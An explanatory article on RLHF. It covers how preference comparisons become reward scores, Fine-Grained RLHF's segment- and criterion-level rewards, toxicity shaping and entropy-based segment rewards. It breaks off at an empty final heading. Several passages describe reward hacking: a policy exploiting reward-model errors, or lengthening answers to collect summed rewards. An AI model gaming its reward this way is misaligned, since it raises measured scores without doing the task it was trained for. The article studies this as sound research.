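# Fine-grained human feedback in RLHF: rewards by segment and by criterion, and what a single reward score loses

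## How does RLHF turn human judgements into one number?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. It suits tasks where people can recognise a good result but would struggle to define one. Researchers first tried it on simulated robots and Atari games, and since 2019 they have applied it to language models, which write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that most later work starts from. OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, then trained ChatGPT by nearly the same methods.

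*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as one of three methods that developers now combine after a model's initial training on large amounts of text. The other two are imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the result. RLHF covers what no program can check, such as tone, style and the many small things that make people like one answer more than another.

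RLHF usually gives each response a holistic reward, a single score for everything good or bad about the whole text. Fine-grained feedback instead specifies where a response is good or bad, in what respect, or both. To judge whether such feedback is worth collecting, a developer needs to know what the single score loses, and therefore how that score is produced.

### From a comparison to a score

RLHF starts with a language model that has already learned from written examples to answer a question instead of just continuing the text. InstructGPT's developers used about 13,000 prompts for this stage. The model being trained, called the policy, then writes two responses to a prompt such as "Why do some years have 366 days, and how can I tell which ones?"

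Response A: "The Earth takes about 365 and a quarter days to go round the Sun, so a calendar of 365 days slips by about a day every four years. An extra day in February, which is also the month of Valentine's Day, corrects this. Pope Gregory XIII invented the leap year in 1582."

Response B: "Years that divide by four have 366 days, except century years that do not divide by 400."

An annotator reads two responses to a prompt, A and B, and picks B. This choice is called a preference comparison, and the dataset records it as the prompt, the two responses and the fact that B won. Annotators don't have to write an ideal answer, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out is often much harder than comparing two candidates, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. OpenAI's labellers ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36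 comparisons.

A second model, the reward model, has to predict these choices. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new output layer that emits a single number, the score $r(x, y)$ of response $y$ to prompt $x$. To get from two scores to a prediction, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s that statisticians also use to rank sports teams:

$$P(B \text{ beats } A) = \sigma\big(r(x, B) - r(x, A)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

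Suppose the reward model currently gives A a score of 0.4 and B a score of 1.2. The difference is 0.8, and $1/(1 + e^{-0.8})$ comes to 0.69, so the model predicts that B wins 69% of the time. Training then minimises the average, over all comparisons, of the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

The annotator picked B, so the loss on this pair is 0.37. If the annotator had picked A, it would have been 1.17. Training on each comparison raises the chosen response's score relative to the other's, and the size of the push equals the probability the model gave to the other outcome. That probability is 0.31 here, and it is close to zero for a pair the model already predicts correctly and with confidence.

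Only the difference between the two scores matters in this formula. Adding 10 to both leaves every prediction unchanged, which is why Liu and colleagues stress that comparisons can identify only relative rewards. The formula predicts that people will choose an answer scored 1.2 over one scored 0.4 in 69% of comparisons, but a score of 1.2 alone doesn't show that an answer is good. Ouyang and colleagues had to set a zero point themselves, which they did by shifting the scores so that their labellers' own written answers averaged zero.

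### From a score to a trained policy

Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to write higher-scoring responses. The policy responds to a new prompt, the reward model scores the response, and an algorithm makes the response's tokens more likely if it did better than expected and less likely if it did worse. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this. In PPO, a separate network called the value model uses the text up to a given token to predict the final score. The token's advantage is the difference between the actual score and this prediction. PPO also limits the size of each update. With the limit at 0.2, a typical setting, it stops raising a token's probability once the token is 20% more likely than when the policy generated it.

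A second restraint applies to training as a whole. The reward model is a stand-in for people's judgement, and it has seen only so many texts. If the policy wanders far from the sort of text that the annotators compared, it can find answers that score well and are bad, which is reward hacking: raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Developers therefore charge the policy for drifting away from a frozen copy of its starting point, the reference model. They maximise

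$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model, and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the probabilities of the one have moved from those of the other. In practice each token pays $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities. The experiments in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) ran with $\beta$ at 0.05, so a token to which the policy gives a probability of 0.5 and the reference model 0.25 costs $0.05 \times \log 2$, or about 0.035.

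This penalty is so weak that the policy exactly maximising the objective would almost always write B instead of A, even though only 69% of choices favoured B. That policy multiplies the reference model's odds of writing B instead of A by $e^{(r_B - r_A)/\beta}$. With a score gap of 0.8 and $\beta$ at 0.05, the exponent is 16 and the factor is nearly nine million. Real training may not get close to the exact maximum.

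Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the same comparisons, most often with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Lambert describes this as solving the same optimisation problem with fewer components.

### When the score arrives

The policy writes response A in about sixty tokens, and PPO can handle a reward at each of them, but standard RLHF supplies only one. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) defines the reward at token $t$ as the reward model's score if $t$ is the last token, and zero otherwise. The KL penalty applies to every token, but it measures distance from the reference model, not the token's quality.

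So the earlier tokens get no direct signal about quality, and the algorithm has to determine which of them contributed to the score, a problem called credit assignment. PPO uses the value model for this. In Lambert's example, the rewards along a response are all zero until a final 0.73, while the value model's predictions rise from 0.45 near the start to 0.73 at the end. Subtracting each prediction from the final reward gives the early token an advantage of 0.28 and the last token an advantage of zero. The early tokens do get credit this way, but it depends on the value model's estimates, and the value model was itself trained on scores given only at the end of a response.

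Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular successor of PPO for reasoning tasks, samples a group of responses to the same prompt, compares each score with the group's average, and in its usual form gives every token of a response the same advantage. If response A scores 0.4 in a group that averages 0.8, training makes all sixty of its tokens less likely, including those in its first sentence, which is correct and useful.

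A single score per response can still train the model. Over many thousands of samples, correct sentences turn up in good answers more often than in bad ones, so undeserved rewards and penalties tend to cancel out while deserved ones add up. The training signal is still noisy, and the noise probably grows with the length of the response, since more tokens then share one number. Wu and colleagues make this argument about long answers, for which they regard a single score as too sparse a signal for reliable training.

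### What a comparison leaves out

Instead of choosing the better response, the annotator could mark three things in response A.

| Words in response A | What is wrong | What the mark applies to |
|---|---|---|
| "which is also the month of Valentine's Day" | Irrelevant | One clause |
| "Pope Gregory XIII invented the leap year in 1582." | False: Julius Caesar's calendar already had leap years, and Gregory changed the rule for century years | One sentence |
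| (none) | Never explains how to tell which years are leap years | The whole answer |

The comparison recorded only that B beat A. An annotator who noticed all three faults and one who merely found A too long would have left the same entry in the dataset. Wu and colleagues, who turned marks of this kind into separate rewards, told the workers who supplied comparisons to base their choices on all the errors they could find. They did not ask these workers to write the errors down, so the comparisons recorded only the choices.

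The marks do not show whether a false sentence about a pope is worse than a missing rule, or which of the two responses the annotator would prefer overall. A comparison records that overall preference but not the reasons for it. The missing rule also has no words to attach a mark to, so a scheme that judged only stretches of text could not record it.

### Places, criteria and people

A single score covers the whole response, so response A's correct first sentence and its false last one share one number. This is a credit assignment problem, and the score itself may be sound. If it is, enough samples will in principle show which sentences raise it and which lower it. Rewards for separate segments (stretches of the response that each get their own reward) would then mainly make training faster and less noisy.

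A single score also merges criteria, the respects in which people judge responses, such as factuality or relevance. More samples do not separate them, because they only teach the policy more exactly what raises the combined score. Liu and colleagues use a real pair of responses from PRISM, a public feedback dataset, as their running example. A person asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, which was more up to date, but also longer, more polite and more hedged. A reward model can fit this pair equally well by rewarding hedging or by rewarding correct names. Other pairs may separate the two, if the dataset contains them.

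InstructGPT's reward scores also reflect a choice about which criteria matter most. Ouyang and colleagues report that their criteria could conflict, as when a user asks for something harmful. They put helpfulness to the user first for the training data, but told labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, since that was what they "really care about". Labellers also answered yes-or-no questions about individual outputs, such as whether the output made things up or gave harmful advice, and these answers were used for evaluation. The reward model's loss contains only the rankings, so the scores include the priority given to helpfulness, with no separate term that a developer could later adjust to reduce it.

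Finally, the score merges the preferences of different people. Suppose a hundred annotators see responses A and B, and 69 of them pick B. Perhaps they all find the choice close, and any of them might have chosen differently on another day. Or perhaps 69 of them want a rule and would always pick B, while the other 31 want the reason and would always pick A. The Bradley-Terry model fits the same gap of 0.8 between the two scores in both cases. In the second case, the score is less like a measure of quality than a tally of votes (close to what voting theorists call a Borda count), and a policy trained to maximize it will favor the kind of response the 69 prefer.

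How much this matters depends on who does the judging. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four fifths of the labellers and tested them on the rest, accuracy fell from 72.4% to 69.6%. This small drop suggests that the labellers did not split into groups with very different standards. But they were a team of about 40 contractors, chosen by a screening test and working from OpenAI's written instructions. A separate group that had not been screened agreed with each other slightly more often, 77.3% of the time, though they came from the same suppliers. Ouyang and colleagues say that the procedure fits the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", and they do not claim to have captured human values in general.

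Combining criteria and combining people's judgements both affect what is being valued, which credit assignment takes as given, so these problems need different remedies. A developer could give a reward after every sentence, each based on overall quality. The policy would then get feedback sooner on which sentence was bad, but each reward would still mix factuality with politeness. Giving separate scores for factuality, relevance and completeness at the last token would keep the criteria apart but wouldn't show which sentence was false. Even with both changes, each score would still average the labellers' disagreements, unless someone also recorded who had judged what.

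## How are marked errors turned into rewards, and did it work?

In 2023 Wu and colleagues combined separate criteria with more frequent rewards. Their method, Fine-Grained RLHF, scores a response on relevance, factuality and completeness, and it gives the relevance and factuality scores during the response instead of at the last token. They tested it on long-form question answering, in which a model writes a paragraph that answers a question and adds the background a reader needs. The policy was T5-large, which has fewer than a billion parameters, so the results are now dated.

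### What the workers marked

The questions came from ASQA, an existing dataset of ambiguous factual questions. For example, "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?" has two correct answers, because Robert Borden handed over to Arthur Meighen that year. Each question comes with Wikipedia passages that contain the facts, so the model mostly has to select and combine what it reads. ASQA also includes a human-written reference answer for each question, with an average length of about 65 words.

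The researchers trained T5-large on 1,000 of these reference answers to produce their starting policy. This model then answered the other 2,853 training questions and 500 development questions (used for checking and tuning). The researchers kept another 948 questions for the final test. Fifteen workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, marked the errors in one answer per question. The researchers chose the workers after reviewing about 70 submissions to a qualifying test. The questions, passages, answers and feedback together form the dataset QA-FEEDBACK.

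Workers could mark a stretch of text as irrelevant, repetitive, incoherent, inconsistent with the passages, or impossible to verify from them. They also listed the passage sentences whose information was missing from the answer, then rewrote the answer to fix everything they had marked. Wu and colleagues grouped the five kinds of marked text into two categories, based on whether a worker needs the passages to spot the error, and made missing information a third.

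| Criterion | What counts as an error | Segment | How often two workers agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Sub-sentence | 83% |
| Factuality | A claim that the passages contradict or do not support | Sentence | 92% |
| Completeness | Missing information that the passages contain | Whole answer | 85% |

The researchers chose the segment sizes based on where workers agreed. Two workers marked each of 300 answers, and they seldom chose exactly the same words. But they mostly agreed on whether a sub-sentence (the text between commas, semicolons or the ends of the sentence) contained something irrelevant, and on whether a sentence contained a factual error. The researchers therefore extended each irrelevance mark to the whole sub-sentence and each factual-error mark to the whole sentence.

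The 85% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because some of it would be expected by chance. Workers judged 75% of the answers incomplete, and two people who each said "incomplete" at random 75% of the time would agree on 62.5% of answers. The workers' actual agreement was well above that.

Workers could give each stretch of text only one label, and irrelevance took precedence, so they did not check irrelevant text for truth. This partly explains why 76% of the marked stretches are relevance errors and only 24% factual ones. Workers also saw the reference answer while they marked, and the instructions told them to treat background information as crucial if the reference answer used it. Wu and colleagues did this to keep the comparison with models trained on reference answers fair, and they say the method doesn't need it in practice. But it gave workers something close to an answer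 key for relevance and completeness. People marking open-ended chat would have to decide for themselves what background a reader needs, and they would probably agree less.

Marking the errors in an answer took about six minutes and cost $1.65 on average. For the rival method, the same workers compared four answers to each question, judging all six pairs, which took just as long. The two kinds of feedback cost the same per question, so neither method had the advantage of more annotation effort on each one. Writing a reference answer takes about 15 minutes.

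### From marks to three reward models

The relevance model is a classifier built on Longformer, a language model designed for long texts. Its input is the question and the answer, with a separator before each sub-sentence, and at each separator it predicts whether the next sub-sentence contains an error. A sub-sentence gets the error label if a relevance mark overlaps any part of it. In the leap-year answer, "An extra day in February, which is also the month of Valentine's Day, corrects this" splits into three sub-sentences at its commas, and the middle one would get the error label. The researchers dropped marks shorter than five words, which mostly covered very little information or came from especially strict workers. This left 7,379 sub-sentences with an error and 8,059 without.

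The factuality model works the same way on whole sentences, but its input also includes the passages. Its training data contained 1,600 sentences with an error and 3,411 without. Sentences with a relevance mark but no factuality mark did not count in training, because nobody had checked them for factual errors.

Each classifier's prediction becomes a reward of +1 for "no error" or −1 for "error". A sentence that the classifier rates as slightly more likely to be false than true gets the same −1 as one that is certainly false.

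Missing information has no location in the text, so the completeness model gives one score to the whole answer. Wu and colleagues trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of answers that a program compared, using the workers' corrected answers. The program matched each sub-sentence of a corrected answer to the passage sentence that shared the most words with it, which produced a list of the passage sentences that a good answer draws on. It then sampled four new answers from the starting policy, made the same kind of list for each, and used the lists to decide which answer in a pair was more complete. This gave 6,821 pairs. The researchers checked 50 matches by hand and found more than 90% correct, a sign of how much T5-large copied from the passages. Matching by shared words would be less reliable with a model that paraphrased more.

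None of the three models was especially accurate. On sub-sentences from the development questions, the relevance model matched the human label 69.6% of the time, well below the 83% agreement between two workers. All of the mistakes in a sample of 20 involved background information, where it is hard to judge how much is too much. The factuality model reached 77.8%, but 68% of the sentences in its training data had no error, so if the development sentences were similar, always predicting "no error" would have scored about 68%. The model often went wrong on sentences that rephrased the passages instead of copying them. It did much better on the part of the answer that directly addresses the question, where it caught more than 80% of the factual errors. That part contained over 80% of all the factual errors that workers had marked.

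### Adding the rewards up

The reward at token $t$ combines the three models with the KL penalty:

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3} \sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x, y, j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $k$ runs over the criteria, and the answer has $L_k$ segments under criterion $k$. $R_k(x, y, j)$ is the reward for segment $j$, $w_k$ is the weight of the criterion, and $T_j^k$ is the position of the segment's last token. $\mathbb{1}$ is one if the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise, so each reward is added at the last token of its segment. The weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness.

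Wu and colleagues illustrate the method with a two-sentence answer to the question of whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The first sentence states that water takes longer to boil at high altitudes, which is relevant but false. The second gives a reason, that the boiling point falls with altitude, which is relevant and true. Neither sentence contains a comma, so each is also a single sub-sentence.

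| When the reward arrives | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first sentence | +0.3 | −0.5 | | −0.2 |
| After the second sentence | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +1.1 |

In the same illustration, RLHF with a holistic reward gives the whole answer −0.35 at the last token.

The fine-grained rewards add up to +0.9 even though the answer gets the question wrong. PPO can still penalize the error because it trains on the difference between the rewards and the value model's predictions. Suppose the value model initially predicts a total of 1.9, the reward for two faultless sentences (0.8 for the first and 1.1 for the second). The first sentence gets −0.2 and the value model predicts 1.1 for the rest, so the expected total drops from 1.9 to 0.9. The second sentence then gets exactly the predicted 1.1. Ignoring the KL penalty, the shortfall of 1.0 counts entirely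 against the first sentence, and the second sentence's tokens have an advantage of zero. The last token of the first sentence has an advantage of −1.0. At the setting used in this experiment, this shrinks by 5% with each token further back, so a token ten places earlier has an advantage of about −0.6.

With the single reward of −0.35, the value model would have to infer which sentence is faulty. The fine-grained rewards identify that sentence directly, provided the classifier is right.

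The weights alone don't show how much each criterion affects the total reward. Relevance and completeness both have a weight of 0.3, but completeness counts once per answer and relevance counts once per sub-sentence, and the training answers had between five and six sub-sentences on average. Changing five sub-sentences from irrelevant to relevant raises the total by 3.0. The average completeness score stayed between about −0.2 and 0.7 in every version of the experiment, and moving from the bottom of that range to the top raises the total by less than 0.3.

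### Do longer answers collect more reward?

The formula adds up rewards over segments, so a longer answer can receive more of them. An extra sentence without commas adds 0.8 if neither classifier detects an error in it. Even a true but irrelevant one adds 0.2, since it loses 0.3 for relevance and gains 0.5 for factuality. Such a sentence lowers the total only when it contains two irrelevant sub-sentences, and then by 0.1.

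The average approval rates support the same conclusion. After training, the relevance model approved 51.3% of the policy's sub-sentences on the test questions, and the factuality model approved 81.6% of its sentences. An average sub-sentence therefore received $0.3 \times (0.513 - 0.487)$, or less than 0.01, for relevance, while an average sentence received $0.5 \times (0.816 - 0.184)$, or about 0.32, for factuality. Based on these figures, the factuality reward should make answers longer and the relevance reward should limit their length. This is an inference from the formula and leaves out the KL penalty, but two of Wu and colleagues' experiments bear on it.

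In one experiment, the researchers varied the relevance weight and kept the other two fixed. Lowering it from 0.4 to 0.3 to 0.2 raised the average answer length from 75 to 99 to 110. The share of sentences approved by the factuality model also rose, from 76% to 82% to 86%, while the approval rate for relevance fell from 64% to 51% to 43%. For a question about when France joined the American Revolution, all three answers began with the same three sentences, copied from a passage. The medium-length answer added a sentence about Britain declaring war on France, and the longest answer extended that sentence with the names of two treaties.

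Wu and colleagues present this as a way to customise a model for people who want shorter or fuller answers. It does change the length, but each setting requires its own training run, and a model trained to give shorter answers is also less accurate.

In the other experiment, they removed one reward model at a time. These are the results on the development questions. The relevance and factuality columns show the share of segments the classifiers approved.

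| Rewards used | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 51.4% | 73.5% | 0.065 | 97 |
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.266 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.742 | 179 |
| Without factuality | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.177 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.123 | 94 |

Without the relevance reward, average answer length rose to 179, and the policy copied long stretches of the passages. The share of sentences judged factual fell from 82.5% to 77.1%, so a factuality reward averaged over sentences would have fallen too. But the answers had many more sentences, and if these were about as long as before, the total factuality reward per answer rose by nearly half. The policy therefore moved in the direction that a summed reward favours.

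The row without the factuality reward is also consistent with the inference. Removing that reward shortened the answers by 24, to well below the starting policy's length, while removing the completeness reward shortened them by only 8. The larger drop without factuality may be surprising, since completeness is the criterion that rewards giving more information.

Wu and colleagues offer a different explanation, which doesn't depend on summing the rewards. The relevance model penalises background information, which discourages the policy from copying the passages. Copying is the safest way to be factual, so a policy that copies less makes more mistakes. Copied answers also tend to be long, so under this explanation a factuality reward would lengthen answers even if it were averaged. Both effects are probably at work. A training run with averaged rewards would show how much each contributes,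 but Wu and colleagues don't report one.

With all three rewards in place, length rose only from 97 to 102, so the incentive to write more did little harm here. This was partly because the researchers had tried a range of weights for relevance and completeness and kept a combination with which all three rewards increased during training. Another task, or a policy better at generating true statements, might need different weights.

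Answers to a question about the cost of raising the *Costa Concordia*, a cruise ship that ran aground in 2012, show what each reward contributed. The passages give a total of about $2 billion for the whole disaster, including compensation and scrapping, but no figure for raising the ship. With all three rewards, the policy described the accident and correctly gave $2 billion as the total cost. Without the relevance reward, it recounted the salvage at length and stated the total twice. Without the factuality reward, its one-sentence answer wrongly gave $2 billion as the cost of raising the ship. Without the completeness reward, it left out the accident and gave a sister ship's delivery date as the *Costa Concordia*'s.

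The rewards also conflicted during training. Relevance rose quickly for the first 250 steps and then declined, while completeness fell at first and then recovered. Factuality rose throughout. Relevance and completeness resemble precision and recall in search, because a shorter answer tends to contain less irrelevant text but omit more of what is needed. The three rewards eventually settled at a compromise that depends on their weights.

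### How it compared with a holistic reward

Wu and colleagues call the rival method preference RLHF. It uses a single reward model of the usual kind, which they trained on the 14,981 pairwise judgements by workers that remained after removing ties. Training with three reward models instead of one took only about 1% longer.

The workers, rather than the reward models, then judged the results by marking errors in answers to 200 test questions. Fine-Grained RLHF produced fewer factual and relevance errors than preference RLHF. Both methods produced a good deal fewer factual errors than the starting policy. On relevance, preference RLHF did worse than the starting policy, and Fine-Grained RLHF did only slightly better than the starting policy.

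The reward models' scores on the full test set show a similar pattern. The share of sentences approved for factuality rose from 74.9% for the starting policy to 78.1% with preference RLHF and 81.6% with fine-grained rewards. For relevance, the share fell from 51.3% to 48.2% with preference RLHF and stayed at 51.3% with fine-grained rewards. These scores are less reliable than the human marks, because the fine-grained policy was trained against the same reward models and could have learned to exploit their mistakes.

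Workers also compared pairs of answers. On completeness, they preferred the fine-grained answer in 19.5% of cases and the other in 9.5%, with 71% ties. On overall quality, they preferred the fine-grained answer in 30.5% of cases and the other in 24.5%, with 45% ties.

On 200 questions, the overall result was 61 wins against 49. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance almost 30% of the time. For completeness, the result was 39 wins against 19, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. So the experiment gives fairly good evidence that training on specific criteria improves answers on those criteria, but only weak evidence that people like the answers better overall.

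The weak result is still some evidence for Fine-Grained RLHF, which did at least about as well as Preference RLHF without training on any overall judgements. Preference RLHF was trained on exactly this kind of judgement, from the same workers.

Workers also found the fine-grained policy's answers more factual than those of another copy of T5-large, which the researchers had trained to imitate reference answers for all 3,853 training questions. They preferred the fine-grained policy on completeness too, but the margin (22% to 17%) could easily be chance. At 15 minutes each, the 3,853 reference answers took about 960 hours to write. The fine-grained policy needed 1,000 reference answers and 2,853 sets of marks, or about 535 hours of work. A developer would save that much time only if workers could mark errors equally well without a reference answer to look at.

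### What could explain the lead

The results don't show which of the two changes helped. Fine-Grained RLHF replaced preference RLHF's single overall judgement with three criteria, and its single reward at the end of the answer with rewards throughout. Separating the effects of these changes would take at least one more version, such as one that scores all three criteria but gives every score at the last token. Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include such a version. Removing a reward model, as in the table above, removes both a criterion and the rewards it gives during the answer. The researchers' other experiment, on toxic text, varied only how often rewards were given, but it used a single criterion and a different task.

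The evaluation also favored the fine-grained method, because the same workers who had marked errors for training marked them again for the evaluation, under the same definitions. If the definition of relevance was too strict about background information, for example, the policy learned that strictness and scored better for it. The overall comparison depends less on these definitions, and the fine-grained method's lead was smallest there.

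Preference RLHF may also have done worse because its reward model was poor. On the development questions, the model predicted the workers' choices only 57.2% of the time, where chance would give 50%. InstructGPT's reward models reached about 72% on their own labellers' choices, but they were far larger and used different data. A better holistic reward model might have closed the gap.

Wu and colleagues compare the preference model's 57.2% with the completeness model's 70.9%, and take the difference as support for their view that overall quality is more ambiguous and subjective than a specific fault. But the two figures measure success on different kinds of labels. The preference model had to predict what people chose after weighing every error they could find. The completeness model had to predict labels that a program computed from shared words, at least in training, and the development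 pairs were presumably labeled the same way. Labels that follow a fixed rule may be easier for a model to learn, however ambiguous the underlying criterion is. A fairer test would ask the same people to compare the same pairs, once on completeness and once overall, and train a model on each set of answers.

Agreement between workers is better evidence for the same view. The researchers say that workers agreed more on each kind of mark than on pairwise comparisons because the definitions were more concrete. They give no agreement figure for the comparisons, so the size of the difference is unknown. The difference may also come partly from the reference answer, which showed workers what background to expect but not how to weigh a false sentence against a missing one.

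The two methods also had different settings. The researchers tuned both over the same range of learning rates and KL penalties, but the fine-grained version also had reward weights to tune. Its KL penalty, which discourages drift from the starting policy, ended up at 0.3, against 0.2 for preference RLHF. The fine-grained version is therefore unlikely to have improved more just because it was allowed to change more.

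### Would it work with larger models?

Much of the method relied on T5-large copying from the passages, which it could do wherever its predictions were uncertain. The completeness labels came from matching words with the passages, and the factuality model did worst on sentences that rephrased the passages. A stronger model rephrases more, so the labels and the factuality model would probably both need replacing before the method could be used on one. Wu and colleagues met a version of this problem in 2023 when they compared their answers with ChatGPT's. They read ChatGPT's answers themselves instead of scoring them, because reward models trained on T5-large's output might not work on ChatGPT's.

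They also left open how the size of the reward and value models affects the result. A larger value model might trace a single final score to the sentence at fault, which would make rewards along the way less useful. But larger reward models would make fewer mistakes, and a fine-grained method might gain more from this because it uses them many times per answer.

Someone has to choose the criteria and segments for each new task, whatever the size of the model, and Wu and colleagues describe this as considerable manual work. The choice can also go wrong. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, which examines human feedback for image generators, found that in some settings detailed feedback led to worse models than coarse feedback collected on the same budget. Detailed feedback did help in controlled settings where the relevant attributes were known in advance. QA-FEEDBACK is much closer to those settings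 than to ordinary chat, because the researchers had fixed three kinds of error beforehand, the passages determined what counted as true, and a reference answer indicated what to include.

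## Does rewarding each segment help, and how long should a segment be?

Wu and colleagues' experiment on toxic text used one criterion and varied only the timing of the rewards. They trained GPT-2 large, a 2019 model already dated in 2023, to continue prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 sentences from the web that tend to make GPT-2 produce offensive text. The rewards came from Perspective, a toxicity detector trained on millions of human annotations. It scores text from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic).

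### Paying each sentence for the change it makes

In the holistic version of the experiment, the policy got one reward at the last token, $1 - P(y)$, where $P(y)$ is Perspective's score for the whole continuation. In the fine-grained version it got a reward after every sentence, equal to the drop in the score that the sentence caused:

$$P(y_1 \ldots y_{j-1}) - P(y_1 \ldots y_j)$$

Suppose a continuation has three sentences, and the text so far scores 0.05 for toxicity after the first, 0.60 after the second and 0.55 after the third. If an empty text scores 0, the rewards are −0.05, −0.55 and +0.05. The second sentence, which contains an insult, gets nearly all of the penalty, while the harmless sentences around it get rewards close to zero.

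These rewards add up to −0.55, while the holistic reward is 0.45. The difference of exactly 1 is no accident. Every intermediate score enters the sum once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum telescopes:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{L} \big[P(y_1 \ldots y_{j-1}) - P(y_1 \ldots y_j)\big] = P(\varnothing) - P(y)$$

The two totals differ by $1 - P(\varnothing)$, which is the same for every continuation. The difference in total reward between any two continuations is therefore the same in both versions. The KL penalty is also the same, so the same policy is optimal under both. This was not true of the question-answering rewards, where an extra sentence could raise the total.

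The scheme is a case of potential-based reward shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. They studied how to give extra rewards along the way to an agent that rarely receives its real reward. If the agent gets a bonus for approaching a goal and no penalty for moving away, it can collect bonuses forever by walking in circles. To prevent this, they chose a function $\Phi$ of the agent's situation, called the potential, and added a reward of $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for each move from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor for future rewards. Without discounting, the added rewards sum to zero around any circle. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that rewards of this form leave the optimal policy unchanged whatever the potential. In the toxicity experiment, the potential is minus the Perspective score of the text so far, and $\gamma$ is 1.

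The results differed a good deal all the same.

| Policy | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large before training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| One reward at the end | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| A reward after each sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Toxicity is the highest score among four samples per prompt, averaged over the test prompts and three training runs. Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is under a larger GPT-2 model, and a lower figure suggests more fluent writing. Training with sentence rewards cut toxicity by more than half and barely affected fluency, while training with one reward at the end cut toxicity by about a third and harmed fluency more.

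Since the optimal policy is the same, the gap must come from how close each run got to it. In Wu and colleagues' training curves, toxicity fell much faster under sentence rewards, which fits this explanation. The holistic version might have caught up with more training, but every training step costs developers money, so a method that gets further in the same number of steps is useful even if both would end in the same place.

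Perspective supplied both the rewards and the evaluation, so the figures don't measure how offensive people would find the text. This matters less for the comparison, because both versions could exploit the same detector. The value model is a more serious concern. It was a smaller GPT-2, chosen because memory was limited, and a better one might have narrowed the gap. On the other hand, the continuations had at most 48 tokens, enough for two or three sentences, so the final reward was never far away. Sentence rewards required one query to the detector per sentence instead of one per continuation.

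### Segment rewards without segment labels

Perspective can score the toxicity of an unfinished text as easily as that of a finished one. Nobody has such a detector for overall quality, and preference comparisons record only which complete response people preferred. In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) still learned segment rewards from those comparisons alone.

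Yin and colleagues split the text into segments once, before training the reward model. At each token, the starting language model assigns probabilities to every possible next token, and the entropy of these probabilities measures how uncertain the prediction is. Entropy is low after "Pope Gregory XIII invented the leap", where "year" is nearly certain, and high at the start of a new phrase, where many words are possible. They started a new segment wherever the entropy exceeded 1.75. (With natural logarithms, an even choice among six tokens has an entropy of 1.79.)

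The reward model gives each segment a score $r$, based on the segment and everything before it, and the score of a response with $T$ segments is the average:

$$e(x, y) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the segment and $s_t$ is the text before it. These averages replace the single score in the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The comparisons don't label individual segments, but phrases that answer the question appear more often in winning responses, so a model that gives those phrases high scores predicts the comparisons better. Yin and colleagues chose an average after looking at their data, where the winning responses seemed better per segment, and they say that other datasets may need a different rule.

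The comparisons constrain only the average of a response's segment scores, so many divisions of the credit fit the same data. A model that spread each response's score evenly over its segments could predict the preferred responses equally well. Training tends to produce sensible divisions because one network has to score millions of segments in different contexts, without seeing the text that follows, but a sensible division isn't guaranteed in any particular response.

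Two adjustments follow before PPO uses the scores. The size of a segment's reward depends on where in the response it falls, so Yin and colleagues fitted the mean and the standard deviation of the rewards as functions of the position $p = t/T$:

$$\text{Mean}(p) = w_\mu \log p + b_\mu, \qquad \text{Std}(p) = w_\sigma \log p + b_\sigma$$

They subtracted the mean from each reward and divided by the standard deviation. Then they split the result evenly over the segment's tokens, so a normalized reward of 0.6 on a twelve-token segment gives each token 0.05.

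The first adjustment, subtracting the mean reward for a segment's position, probably discourages rambling as well as stabilising training. The reward model learned from averages of segment rewards, but PPO maximises their sum. If most rewards were positive, the policy could increase the sum just by writing more segments. After the mean is subtracted, a segment that is typical for its position earns about zero, so only a better one raises the total.

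### What the comparison found

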